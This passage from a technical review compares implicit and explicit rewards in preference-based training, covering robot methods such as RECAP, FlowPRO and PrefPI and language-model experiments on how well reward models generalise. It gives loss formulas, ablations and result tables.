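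The closest experiment to this is still the 2023 test of Contrastive Preference Learning, in which both methods learned offline from the same comparisons. It used small policies and did not test new conditions. Work from 2026 controls other factors one at a time. Poyarkov and colleagues keep the reward and the algorithm fixed and vary how the reference policy is used, but they have no preference-trained arm. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes a set-up that would suit the missing experiment. It starts from policies with about 40% success on five simulated tasks and records 500 trials for each. One baseline uses the same preference training but takes its labels from the simulator's true reward instead of an estimate of progress. This comparison varies the source of the labels, but the reward is implicit in both arms.

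## Real-robot experiments on learning from failed attempts

PPO needed about 25,000 trials to reach its best results in simulation, far more than most laboratories could run on a robot arm. Real-robot methods therefore collect tens or hundreds of attempts, train offline on everything recorded so far, and repeat this a few times. With so little data, results depend heavily on how precisely a method can locate the mistake in a failed attempt. RECAP, the training method behind π\*0.6, trains a value function to do this, while FlowPRO relies on a person who stops the robot and demonstrates the right movement.

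### How RECAP labels good and bad actions

A round of RECAP begins with the robot attempting a task, usually on its own. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts also takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues then train a value function on these attempts and the original demonstrations. This is a separate network, smaller than the policy, that takes the camera images and the instruction as input. Each step subtracts one point, and a failure brings a large additional penalty. At any step of a successful attempt, the return is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

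The advantage of an action comes from comparing the prediction before it with the prediction $N$ steps later:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

With $N=50$, or one second of movement, the value function might predict −300 as the arm sets off towards the cup and −240 a second later. The advantage is then −50 − 240 + 300 = 10, so the reach went slightly better than expected. If the gripper then closes too near the rim and the prediction falls to −390 a second later, the advantage of the grip is −50 − 390 + 240 = −200. RECAP can therefore treat the reach as good and the grip as bad, whereas TPO would penalise both equally. This works only if the recorded attempts contain enough poor grips to train the value function to detect them.

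RECAP labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and adds the label to the policy's text input. The policy then trains by ordinary imitation on all the labelled actions, good and bad. During deployment, the input always contains the positive label. This approach suits flow-matching policies because it does not need action probabilities. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive, although they concede that these corrections are not always optimal.

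The value function is a separately trained scorer, so RECAP is an explicit method. But its policy learns by imitating actions that a robot or a person has already carried out, whereas PPO with a reward model searches for actions that score highly. Imitation limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the value function.

### RECAP on laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso with a professional machine. Compared with SFT on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

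On T-shirts and shorts, the SFT policy already succeeded nearly every time, so the gain was mostly in speed. Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections. Box assembly took more data, with each round using 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

Another experiment targeted a single mistake. When a T-shirt lay on the table in a certain way, the SFT policy often failed to fold it with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Here too, the robot learned from its own attempts, without demonstrations of the fix. Because those attempts included both successes and failures, the result does not show how much the failures contributed.

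Two other comparisons on T-shirts and shorts address that question more directly. Training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, gave a worse policy. Amin and colleagues also tried two other training methods with the same value function and data. Advantage-weighted regression imitates actions in proportion to how good they were, so it largely ignores the poor ones. The other method was a version of PPO trained on recorded attempts. Both struggled to improve on SFT, which suggests that labelling poor actions works better than mostly discarding them. However, both started from π0.6, which lacked π\*0.6's earlier training on advantage labels, so the final training method may not explain the whole difference.

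RECAP's experiments provide little evidence about generalisation, because the robot practised in the same setting in which Amin and colleagues tested it. The policy did fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours, and it made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Both runs are impressive demonstrations of reliability, but no other policy ran in that home for comparison. The study also has no DPO or TPO baseline. Independent tests are difficult as well. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which describes a rival method for learning to recover from errors, used an open-source reproduction of RECAP's labelling stage because the official code was not available. It found no evidence that either method dominates.

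### FlowPRO: rewinding the robot to correct a mistake

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an operator watch the robot instead of using a value function. When the operator sees a mistake coming, the arm returns to its position just before the mistake began. A headset displays the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then guides the arm through the right movement. The robot's abandoned movement and the operator's correction form a preference pair, with the correction marked as better.

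Both movements in a pair start from the same state, so the normalising term cancels, as the DPO derivation requires. Rewinding also keeps the robot's earlier correct movements out of the comparison. On the cup task, the operator would rewind to just before the grip, so the faultless reach would not be penalised as it is under TPO. The drawback is that the better movement always comes from a person, whereas GRAPE pairs two of the policy's own attempts. FlowPRO's data therefore contain new expert demonstrations as well as failures, and any test of whether the failures help has to separate their effect from that of the demonstrations.

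The two movements diverge after the shared starting state, so states in the failed segment have no recorded good action. FlowPRO constructs one by interpolation. It finds the nearest point on the operator's path, draws a smooth curve that joins the path a little beyond that point, and follows the path for the rest of a one-second chunk of 50 actions. The bad action is what the robot did next. One correction yields many preference pairs, each comparing two actions from the same state.

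Nobody runs these constructed movements on the robot before training, so one of them could in principle pass through a solid object. To reduce this risk, Wu and colleagues do not start any curves in the last second of a failed segment, when the arm is most likely to be close to a collision. They report no failed trials that they could trace to the interpolation.

The policies in these experiments use flow matching, so a large prediction error stands in for a low probability, as in *CrossVLA*. If $\ell$ is the average squared prediction error for an action, the implicit reward is

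$$r(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)-\ell_\theta(s,a)\big)$$

An action has a positive reward if the trained policy predicts it better than the reference policy does.

### Keeping the implicit reward near zero

Because the DPO loss fixes only the margin, Wu and colleagues add a term that depends on each reward separately, adapted from a method for language models called proximalized preference optimization. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss for one pair is

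$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r^w-r^l)-\frac12\sum_{r\in\{r^w,\,r^l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

The sum is the regulariser. It is smallest when both rewards are zero and grows as either moves away in either direction.

In the earlier worked example, two policies had the same margin, but one had made the successful trial more probable and the other had made it much less probable. The regulariser adds 0.0005 to the loss in the first case and 0.010 in the second (measured from its minimum), so their losses now differ. The difference is tiny here, but with rewards of −100 and −200 the regulariser would add about 150, even though the DPO part of the loss would be practically zero.

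The regulariser also gives the combined loss a minimum at finite rewards. For a single pair considered alone, this minimum occurs when the better action has a reward of about 0.76 and the worse action about −0.76. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two rewards grows.

The full method adds an SFT term, which imitates the better action and has three times the weight of the other two terms. The same loss can be used on demonstrations by treating the demonstrated action as both the better and the worse one. The DPO term then has no effect on training, which leaves only the SFT term and the regulariser.

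### Four two-armed tasks

Wu and colleagues compared methods on four two-armed tasks: fitting two cosmetic containers into a holder, putting a cap on a pen in mid-air, plugging a USB lamp into a power strip held by the other arm, and packing a pen into a zipped pencil case. They started from π0 and π0.5, each fine-tuned on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task. Three rounds of corrections then supplied between 90 and 161 preference pairs per task. Every result comes from three training runs, each tested in 100 trials with varied starting positions. The table averages success rates across the two base policies.

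| Method | Learns from failed segments | Packing | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | No | 87.0% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| DAgger, FlowPRO's data mix | No | 91.5% | 90.5% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| π\*0.6-style labels | Yes | 93.0% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| TPO with regulariser | Yes | 93.5% | 93.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| FlowPRO | Yes | 99.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% |

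FlowPRO came first on every task with both base policies. It failed in 4% of trials, less than half as often as TPO or the π\*0.6-style baseline, and was the fastest. With 2,400 trials per method, its lead of nearly five percentage points cannot be due to chance in the test trials. But the three training runs differ in data order and initial parameters, so they do not measure how much the results depend on the particular corrections the operators gave.

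TPO and the π\*0.6-style baseline performed almost equally well, but the appendix shows that the baseline has no value function, so the result does not establish that implicit and explicit reward work equally well. Wu and colleagues gave a positive label to every state in a correction or demonstration and a negative label to every state in a failed segment. Both methods therefore got their judgements from the operator, and the experiment compares two ways of passing those judgements to the policy, as a label in its input or as a contrast in its loss. It does not test RECAP's main advantage, which is finding the good actions inside a bad attempt.

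The TPO baseline also differs from the original. It sums implicit rewards over a whole segment, as GRAPE does, but adds FlowPRO's regulariser and SFT term, so its 91% does not indicate how GRAPE's own loss would perform on these policies.

The comparison provides some evidence about credit assignment, since FlowPRO and this version of TPO share the same type of loss, and comparing single states beat comparing whole segments by almost five points. Part of that lead may have practical causes. Whole segments take up so much memory that TPO could train on only a sample of their states. TPO's SFT term also covers only the operator's real corrections, while FlowPRO imitates the constructed ones as well.

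The second version of DAgger is the control that GRAPE's experiments lacked. It imitates the corrections, ignores the failed segments, and mixes old and new data in the same proportions as FlowPRO. It scored 89.3%, so FlowPRO gained nearly seven points over it, and TPO and the labels gained about two. The new data mix alone improved ordinary DAgger by five points, so a good part of FlowPRO's 12-point lead over ordinary DAgger did not come from learning from failures. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses the FlowPRO recipe as the last training stage for another base policy, again without a reward or value model.

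### Why plain DPO collapsed on the robot

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time on the packing task, after one round with 40 preference pairs, to see which parts mattered. They tested each policy with the objects in familiar positions and in parts of the workspace that the SFT data had never covered.

| Training loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 91% |
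| Without the SFT term | 88% | 81% |
| SFT alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO plus SFT | 87% | 70% |
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |

Plain DPO ruined the policy. During training, the implicit reward of the good actions dropped below zero and kept falling, to the order of −100. The reward of the bad actions fell further, so the margin between the two stayed positive. Judged by the margin alone, training would have seemed to be going well, but the policy was becoming less likely to reproduce the operator's corrections as well as its own mistakes.

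The formula for the implicit reward helps to explain this. A prediction error cannot go below zero and is probably already small after SFT, so the reward of a good action has little room to rise. The error on the bad action can grow without limit, so the easy way to widen the margin is to predict that action increasingly badly. The prediction of the good action then gets worse too, because it starts from the same state and depends on the same network parameters.

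The way the data enter the loss probably made the collapse worse. In demonstrations and in states on the operator's path, the same action is labelled both better and worse, so these data have no influence on plain DPO. For 25,000 training steps, the policy therefore learned only from states in the 40 failed segments, with nothing to preserve the rest of its skill. GRAPE used a DPO-type loss on a robot without such a collapse, but it made only one pass over its pairs, which may have been too little training for the rewards to diverge.

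Adding the SFT term helped the policy recover by keeping its predictions for good actions accurate. The reward of the bad actions still fell without limit, and DPO plus SFT did slightly worse than SFT alone. That small difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the failed segments helped.

The failed attempts may have helped once the regulariser was in place. The full method beat SFT alone by 4 points in familiar positions and by 16 in new ones. If each figure represents 100 trials, as in the paper's significance tests, the 4-point difference could easily be chance, while the 16-point difference is about three standard errors. According to its formula, the SFT-only policy trained on the same good actions, including the constructed ones, so extra demonstrations do not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that pushing the policy away from bad actions helps it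 avoid nearby mistakes.

The ablation does not quite establish this, though it is plausible. The full method differs from SFT alone in both the contrast with bad actions and the regulariser. The regulariser keeps the policy near its reference, which could by itself protect skills that fine-tuning on 40 corrections might damage. Training a policy with SFT and the regulariser but no contrast would have shown how much the failures contributed. The test of new positions also covers only one task and one kind of change. Wu and colleagues define those positions as absent from the SFT data, so some of the corrections may have covered them.

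### A fitted value function against paired corrections

*SimPT* (2026) reports a simulated comparison in which RECAP does have its value function. The comparison covers seven tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark and trains every method on automatically collected corrections. Its imitation method is HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which corrections come only when the policy starts to go wrong.

| Method | Average success |
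|---|---|
| SFT | 67.3% |
| DPO plus SFT | 63.1% |
| FlowPRO | 71.9% |
| RECAP | 76.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 82.1% |

RECAP's lead over FlowPRO depends on how the corrections were collected, so it doesn't clearly favour explicit scoring. RECAP led when the collection procedure used a graph of task progress. With a simpler procedure based on fixed intervals, FlowPRO led with 76.1%. RECAP must have scored below 74.6% with that procedure, because the progress graph raised its score by more than 1.9 points.

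HG-DAgger beat both, which conflicts with FlowPRO's real-robot results, where the methods that ignored failures came last. In some settings, good corrections may matter more than the use of failures. In both studies, DPO plus SFT was no better than SFT alone. *SimPT* also reports that when data are scarce, RECAP's value function can overfit and its predictions can fluctuate from one moment to the next, which makes the advantage labels unreliable.

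### PrefPI: preferences for behaviour the policy never shows

A policy can only rank movements it has tried. Suppose the arm always lifts the cup about 10 cm on its way to the plate, and someone puts a 15 cm obstacle in its path. None of the recorded attempts clears the obstacle, so no preference pair contains the right movement. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask in *PrefPI* whether preferences can still lead the policy to that movement. They use "out-of-distribution" for movements that the policy almost never produces, while the objects and scene stay the same.

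In each round, the robot makes 30 to 50 attempts and the most preferred ones form a separate set. One network then learns two modes. With a special marker in the instruction it imitates the preferred attempts, and without the marker it imitates all successful attempts so far. To choose a movement, PrefPI exaggerates the difference between the modes:

$$v=v_{\mathrm{all}}+w\,(v_{\mathrm{pref}}-v_{\mathrm{all}})$$

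Here $v$ is the direction in which flow matching refines the noise, and $w$ is 5 in the experiments with π0.5. If one mode would lift the cup 10 cm and the other 11 cm, combining them would give a target of roughly 15 cm. The next round then contains higher lifts to choose from.

This resembles RECAP's use of labels, but with a ranking instead of the value function. The ratio of the probabilities in the two modes acts as an implicit reward. Rho and colleagues prove that raising $w$ never lowers the expected preference score in an idealised version of the method. But this version only reweights attempts that the policy could already make. Producing new movements depends on how well the network extrapolates, which only experiments can show.

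In experiments where a real arm placed a cube on a plate, three rounds of 50 attempts increased the lift height from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm. Five rounds of 30 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and in a third experiment the robot learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, π0.5 carried a bowl 65% higher with the same method, but pushing the behaviour furthest lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

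In PrefPI's π0.5 experiments, both modes learn only from successful attempts. The robot results therefore show what ranking successes against each other can achieve, and are not evidence about learning from failures.

Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with other preference methods in the RoboMimic simulator, using smaller diffusion policies and the same number of preference labels for each method. The other methods included DPO on fresh pairs in every round and FDPP, which trained an explicit reward model on the labels and then improved the policy with a form of PPO. Rho and colleagues retrained that reward model every round. FDPP used about twice as many trials as the other methods because PPO needs trials of its own.

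PrefPI shifted the policy most on two of three tests of unusual behaviour. On the third, FDPP produced a larger shift and a higher success rate, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. But FDPP hardly improved on one of the other tests. DPO moved the policy in the right direction each time, though less than PrefPI. FDPP, which uses an explicit reward model, was therefore the least consistent of the three methods, even with extra trials.

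Rho and colleagues had to modify DPO for this comparison because plain DPO lowered the loss by predicting the worse attempts less and less accurately, the same fault that ruined the policy in the FlowPRO ablation. They capped how much the loss could fall in this way and penalised anything beyond the cap. The fault therefore occurs with diffusion policies as well as flow matching, and with pairs of the policy's own attempts as well as human corrections.

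A further test returned to success as the only preference, using three tasks on which the starting policies succeeded about half the time. PrefPI did well, but imitating only the successful attempts also worked well and was slightly better on two of the three tasks. A 50% success rate provides plenty of good attempts to copy, and the failures seem to add little. FDPP did much worse. Rho and colleagues suspect that 50 labelled attempts per round were too few to train an accurate reward model, and that its errors then misdirected the reinforcement learning.

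Preference training can also change a policy's behaviour more when its initial attempts are more varied. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one version's demonstrations and from 14 to 16 cm in the other's. After preference training, the policy trained on the wider range lifted the bowl to about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached about 20 cm and succeeded only about half the time.

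## Language-model experiments on implicit and explicit rewards

The robot studies compare trained policies, but none of them builds both kinds of reward from the same preference pairs and measures how often each ranks unseen trials correctly. This is easy with language models. The prompt corresponds to the instruction and starting scene, the written answer corresponds to the trial, and the same network can supply either kind of reward. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the form of the reward rather than from fresher data or a better algorithm. Accuracy here means the share of held-out pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

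### A small gap on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on three preference datasets, starting from three language models of two to seven billion parameters. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets. Average accuracy on the held-out pairs was 76.6% for the explicit reward and 76.7% for the implicit one. On the other datasets, the explicit reward averaged 66.3% and the implicit one 63.5%.

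Two further settings changed only the prompts or only the source of the answers. Across the 35 experiments in all five settings, the implicit reward was on average 3 points less accurate than the explicit reward under distribution shift, and 7 points less accurate at worst. The explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data. The average gap was small compared with the accuracy both rewards lost outside their own dataset, which was 10 points for the explicit reward and 13 for the implicit one.

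However, with the smallest model, trained on conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, the implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit reward on two of the five other datasets. It also judged reasoning problems better, at 74% against 62%, though the explicit reward did better on these problems with the other two training sets. Lin and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and ended up with one pass over the data for the explicit reward and two slower passes for the implicit one.

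### One network, two ways of reading out a score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed that difference and looked for the cause of the gap. Their two rewards share the same starting network, data and loss, and differ only in the last step. They checked that both fitted the training pairs about equally well.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns what it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden representation. The explicit reward multiplies the representation of the whole answer by one set of weights $u$ to get a score:

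$$r_{\mathrm{ex}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)$$

The implicit reward uses the layer that predicts the next token, which has a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The reward is the usual log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's.

The difference is easiest to see with one-word answers and a network frozen except for its last layer. Suppose that "yes" beats "no" in training, and the test pair is "certainly" against "nope". One training step changes the explicit score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by an amount proportional to

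$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the better training answer and $y^-$ the worse one. If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", the score of "certainly" goes up, even though the word never occurred in training.

For the implicit reward, the same step changes only the rows for "yes" and "no", leaving those for "certainly" and "nope" unchanged. The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" still change, because all probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal, and the comparison is decided by chance. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at exactly 50%, regardless of how long training lasts or how well the network represents meaning. With enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every pair that the widest-margin dividing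 line through the training representations ranks correctly.

With longer answers, the implicit reward can be less accurate than chance. Training then changes a new answer's score by a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a position in that answer with a position in the training answers. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. For the better training answer, the coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Rewarding "sure" can therefore lower the score of "certainly".

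This derivation assumes frozen representations, and the theorem also assumes one-token answers. Real training satisfies neither assumption, so the experiments have to test whether the effect still occurs.

### Reworded answers and new subjects

The first experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones by hand, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly on old and new prompts. On reworded answers, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's fell to about 2%.

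A score of 2% means that the implicit reward almost always preferred disagreement, the opposite of what it had learned. The wording of the new answers may have exaggerated this. Half of the disagreeing answers in training began with "My", and so did both of the reworded agreeing answers. A model that had learned to give lower scores to answers beginning with "My" would therefore prefer the disagreeing answers in the new pairs. It would still be relying on a surface cue, but other rewordings might have produced a score closer to 50%.

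The second experiment used ordinary preference data and six models with one to eight billion parameters each. Chat training used 2,000 preference pairs and mathematics training used 1,000.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
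| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The largest gap is in the fifth row. The implicit reward learned to rank one collection of mathematical solutions almost perfectly, but its accuracy on another was about chance. Razin and colleagues treat the move between collections as a change of surface form within one subject, although the two benchmarks may also differ in other ways.

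The chat results are harder to attribute to a lack of robustness in the implicit reward. The explicit reward lost about 9 points under rewording and translation, while the implicit reward lost only 4. The implicit reward still did worse because it had already done badly on fresh chat pairs. Razin and colleagues reply that a fresh answer is a kind of rewording, since it shares the meaning of training answers but not their exact words.

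Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data. They trained on far more pairs for only one or two passes, whereas Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs and fitted more than 99% of them. The implicit reward may suffer more when data are scarce and training is long, which would be a problem for robots with only a few dozen pairs. However, in the mathematics experiments both rewards reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs after training on only 1,000, which counts against a general rule.

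After training on chat, the implicit reward did better than the explicit reward on other subjects. It ranked one set of mathematical solutions correctly 74% of the time, against 51% for the explicit reward, and it was 8 points better on code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The implicit reward therefore does not always generalise worse, even for text.

### Other explanations for the gap

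Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This counters a popular explanation that implicit rewards involve a harder task because the same network must do both, and for many problems writing an answer is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, so a correct answer can score highly while remaining extremely improbable. The model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion can stay below three in a billion.

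An experiment confirmed this on a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve. The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On 200 unseen networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%, although the same language model failed to produce a single valid route.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether two technical differences explained the gap. The implicit reward uses the representation at every token, whereas the explicit one uses only the last, so they built an explicit reward that averages over all tokens. They also built an implicit reward with no reference model. Neither change closed the gap, although they ran both checks with only one language model.

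Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) attribute the gap to capacity in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. The implicit reward is computed through a layer with a row of weights for every token, while the explicit reward adds a single row. When they flipped preference labels at random, the implicit reward memorised the labels completely, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. A model that can memorise noise needs more data before its training accuracy is informative. This is compatible with the token-cue account, because the extra weights are attached to tokens. However, capacity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in Razin and colleagues' experiments both rewards fitted nearly all the training pairs and still differed on new ones.

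### When the explicit reward fails

Zhang, Zhou and Cai also asked whether the better scorer leads to a better policy. They used a large reward model to define the true preferences so they could check every result against it. In their main comparison, plain DPO trains on the original pairs. Iterative DPO has the current policy write new answers and a learned explicit reward model rank them. Their own method keeps the original pairs but softens the labels with the explicit model's confidence.

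For example, if the explicit model gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning, an even mix with the original label gives a target of 85%. Training then stops widening the margin once it reaches about 1.7, whereas plain DPO would keep widening it. The table shows how average win rates change as more of the training labels are wrong.

| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
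| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DPO with softened labels | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO with explicit rankings | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, both uses of the explicit model helped. Softening the labels with an implicit reward's confidence worked less well, which fits the accuracy results. But with 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO left the policy worse than before preference training. The explicit model had learned little from such labels, and each round turned its mistakes into new training pairs. Plain DPO also did poorly, but it did not feed a reward model's mistakes back into training. Few robot datasets would have labels this bad, since a success check is right most of the time. The same failure is to be expected, though, on any data where the reward model's predictions are unreliable.

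Reward models can also lose accuracy on new tasks. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) found that reward models trained in text-based simulated environments were very accurate on their training tasks, but their error rose by an average of 138% on unseen ones. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested reward models on prompts that call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with the same backbone. The two models may not have been trained on the same data, so this is weaker evidence than the matched experiments. The best explicit model in the test ranked only 70% of pairs correctly.

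These results fit the conclusion of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, that the relative merits of the two approaches depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how wrong the assumed preference model is.

### A good scorer can be a poor policy

All the accuracy figures above measure how well the trained network judges, but a robot policy has to act. In the route-finding puzzle, the network's judgement was near-perfect, yet none of its attempts succeeded. Plain DPO similarly collapsed in the FlowPRO experiments even though the margins still favoured the good actions.

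Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe a milder version. Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to produce the dropped cup as the successful trial, and training reduces this to 50 times. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward margin is 0.07 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.659. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still 50 times as likely to produce the dropped cup as the successful trial.

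Their formula shows that even perfect training produces a policy that favours the worse answer if the reference policy's log-preference for that answer is larger than the reward difference divided by $\beta$. They consider this a flaw in DPO and add a constraint that pushes the policy itself to favour the better answer. But they acknowledge that reinforcement learning with a correct reward and the same penalty also produces a policy that favours the worse answer. The penalty keeps both methods too close to a bad reference policy, so an explicit reward model would not help unless $\beta$ changed as well.

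*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu et al., 2025) also shows that as the penalty weakens, the best policy under DPO puts all its probability on the single most preferred answer. In a test with three answers that should ideally have received 60%, 30% and 10% of the probability, DPO gave nearly all of it to the first. Maximising an explicit reward without a penalty would do the same. This is often harmless for a robot, since one reliable way of placing a cup is enough, but varied attempts help if training is to continue.

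The second criticism is more serious for robots. If each pair has only one label, as in GRAPE, the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference then restrains the policy only because training stops early or the network cannot change its outputs freely.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, EXPO, has no separate reward model despite the word "explicit" in its name. It drops the implicit reward and states the two aims directly. For one pair, the first of its two versions is

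$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\Big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term compares the policy's probabilities without dividing them by the reference model's. In the cup example, it would still be 3.9 if the failure were 50 times as likely as the success, and would fall to 0.693 only if the two trials were equally likely. The second term trains the policy to imitate samples from the reference model, which preserves behaviour that no pair covers. The other version trains the policy towards a weighted average of the preference label and the reference model's preference.

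In the three-answer test, EXPO recovered the 60–30–10 split. It also improved a poor answer distribution without making a good one worse, which DPO could not do. With a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, both versions had higher win rates than DPO when GPT-4 judged the answers. The first term would cause a problem on robot trials because log-likelihood tends to be higher for short trials, as in GRAPE's score. A 60-step success could easily be more probable than a 120-step failure under a policy that usually fails, so the loss would be low before the policy had learned anything.

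Scoring accuracy matters directly when the scorer produces training data. Lin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one missing for robots. One DPO-trained policy wrote eight answers to each new prompt, and they used either the explicit or the implicit reward to choose the best and worst for another round of DPO. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The experiment covers one small model on one benchmark, but it connects a few points of scoring accuracy to a better policy.

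Best-of-several selection also depends on the scorer, and it is a stricter test than ranking pairs. Zhou and Li's explicit Tulu model picked the right answer out of four only 39% of the time, and the implicit reward 31%, against 25% for guessing. Scoring single steps adds another problem. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training on whole-answer labels never requires an implicit reward to score partial answers correctly. A robot method that took step scores from a TPO-trained policy would have the same problem.

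### What would count as a surface cue in a robot's actions

None of these experiments involved a robot, so everything from here on is inference.

The closest robotic equivalent is a policy like OpenVLA, which divides movements into 256 bins. Bins 130 and 131 have separate entries in the last layer, just as "sure" and "certainly" do in a language model, although they move the arm almost identically. Rewarding one token tends to lower the score of another when both are likely in the same situations, as these bins are. Training on a firm grip recorded at bin 130 could therefore lower the score of the same grip at bin 131. The 50% theorem does not apply here because it concerns tokens absent from training, and even a few trials use many of the 256 bins. The effect is probably milder on a robot than on reworded text.

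This problem should be milder still for flow-matching policies such as π0.5, because they use prediction error in place of probability, and shifting a prediction towards one movement also shifts it towards similar ones. These policies could still learn other superficial features, such as speed, pauses or route length. For instance, a policy trained on FlowPRO's human corrections might learn the operator's style along with the right movement. An explicit reward model that takes video as input could pick up the same cue.

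The type of change also matters. Razin and colleagues' theory concerns unfamiliar answers, and in their agreement experiment the implicit reward performed well on new prompts with familiar answers. A different tablecloth or a reworded instruction is like a new prompt, because the right movements stay the same. A plate in a new place is more like a reworded answer, because it requires new movements. If the token-cue account holds for robots, the implicit reward should do worst when positions change. The limited evidence does not fit this prediction well. In WMPO's tests, DPO fell furthest below its starting policy when the background changed rather than the position, though those differences were close to the level of chance.

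The explicit reward's advantage also depends on representations that group answers by meaning, which language models learn from enormous amounts of text. A VLA policy trained to copy movements may not represent "the cup is on the plate" differently from "the gripper is open above the plate", since the next action can be the same in both cases. A reward head on that network might generalise no better than the implicit reward. Robot reward models usually avoid this problem by using a separate network that sees the final image. This changes both the input and the readout, and the language results don't cover that combination.

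A robot version of the rewording test would be easy to run in a simulator. One could shift the actions in recorded trials by one bin, replay the trials, keep those whose outcome stayed the same, and check whether the implicit reward still ranked the successes above the failures.

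## Benchmarks of explicit reward models for robots

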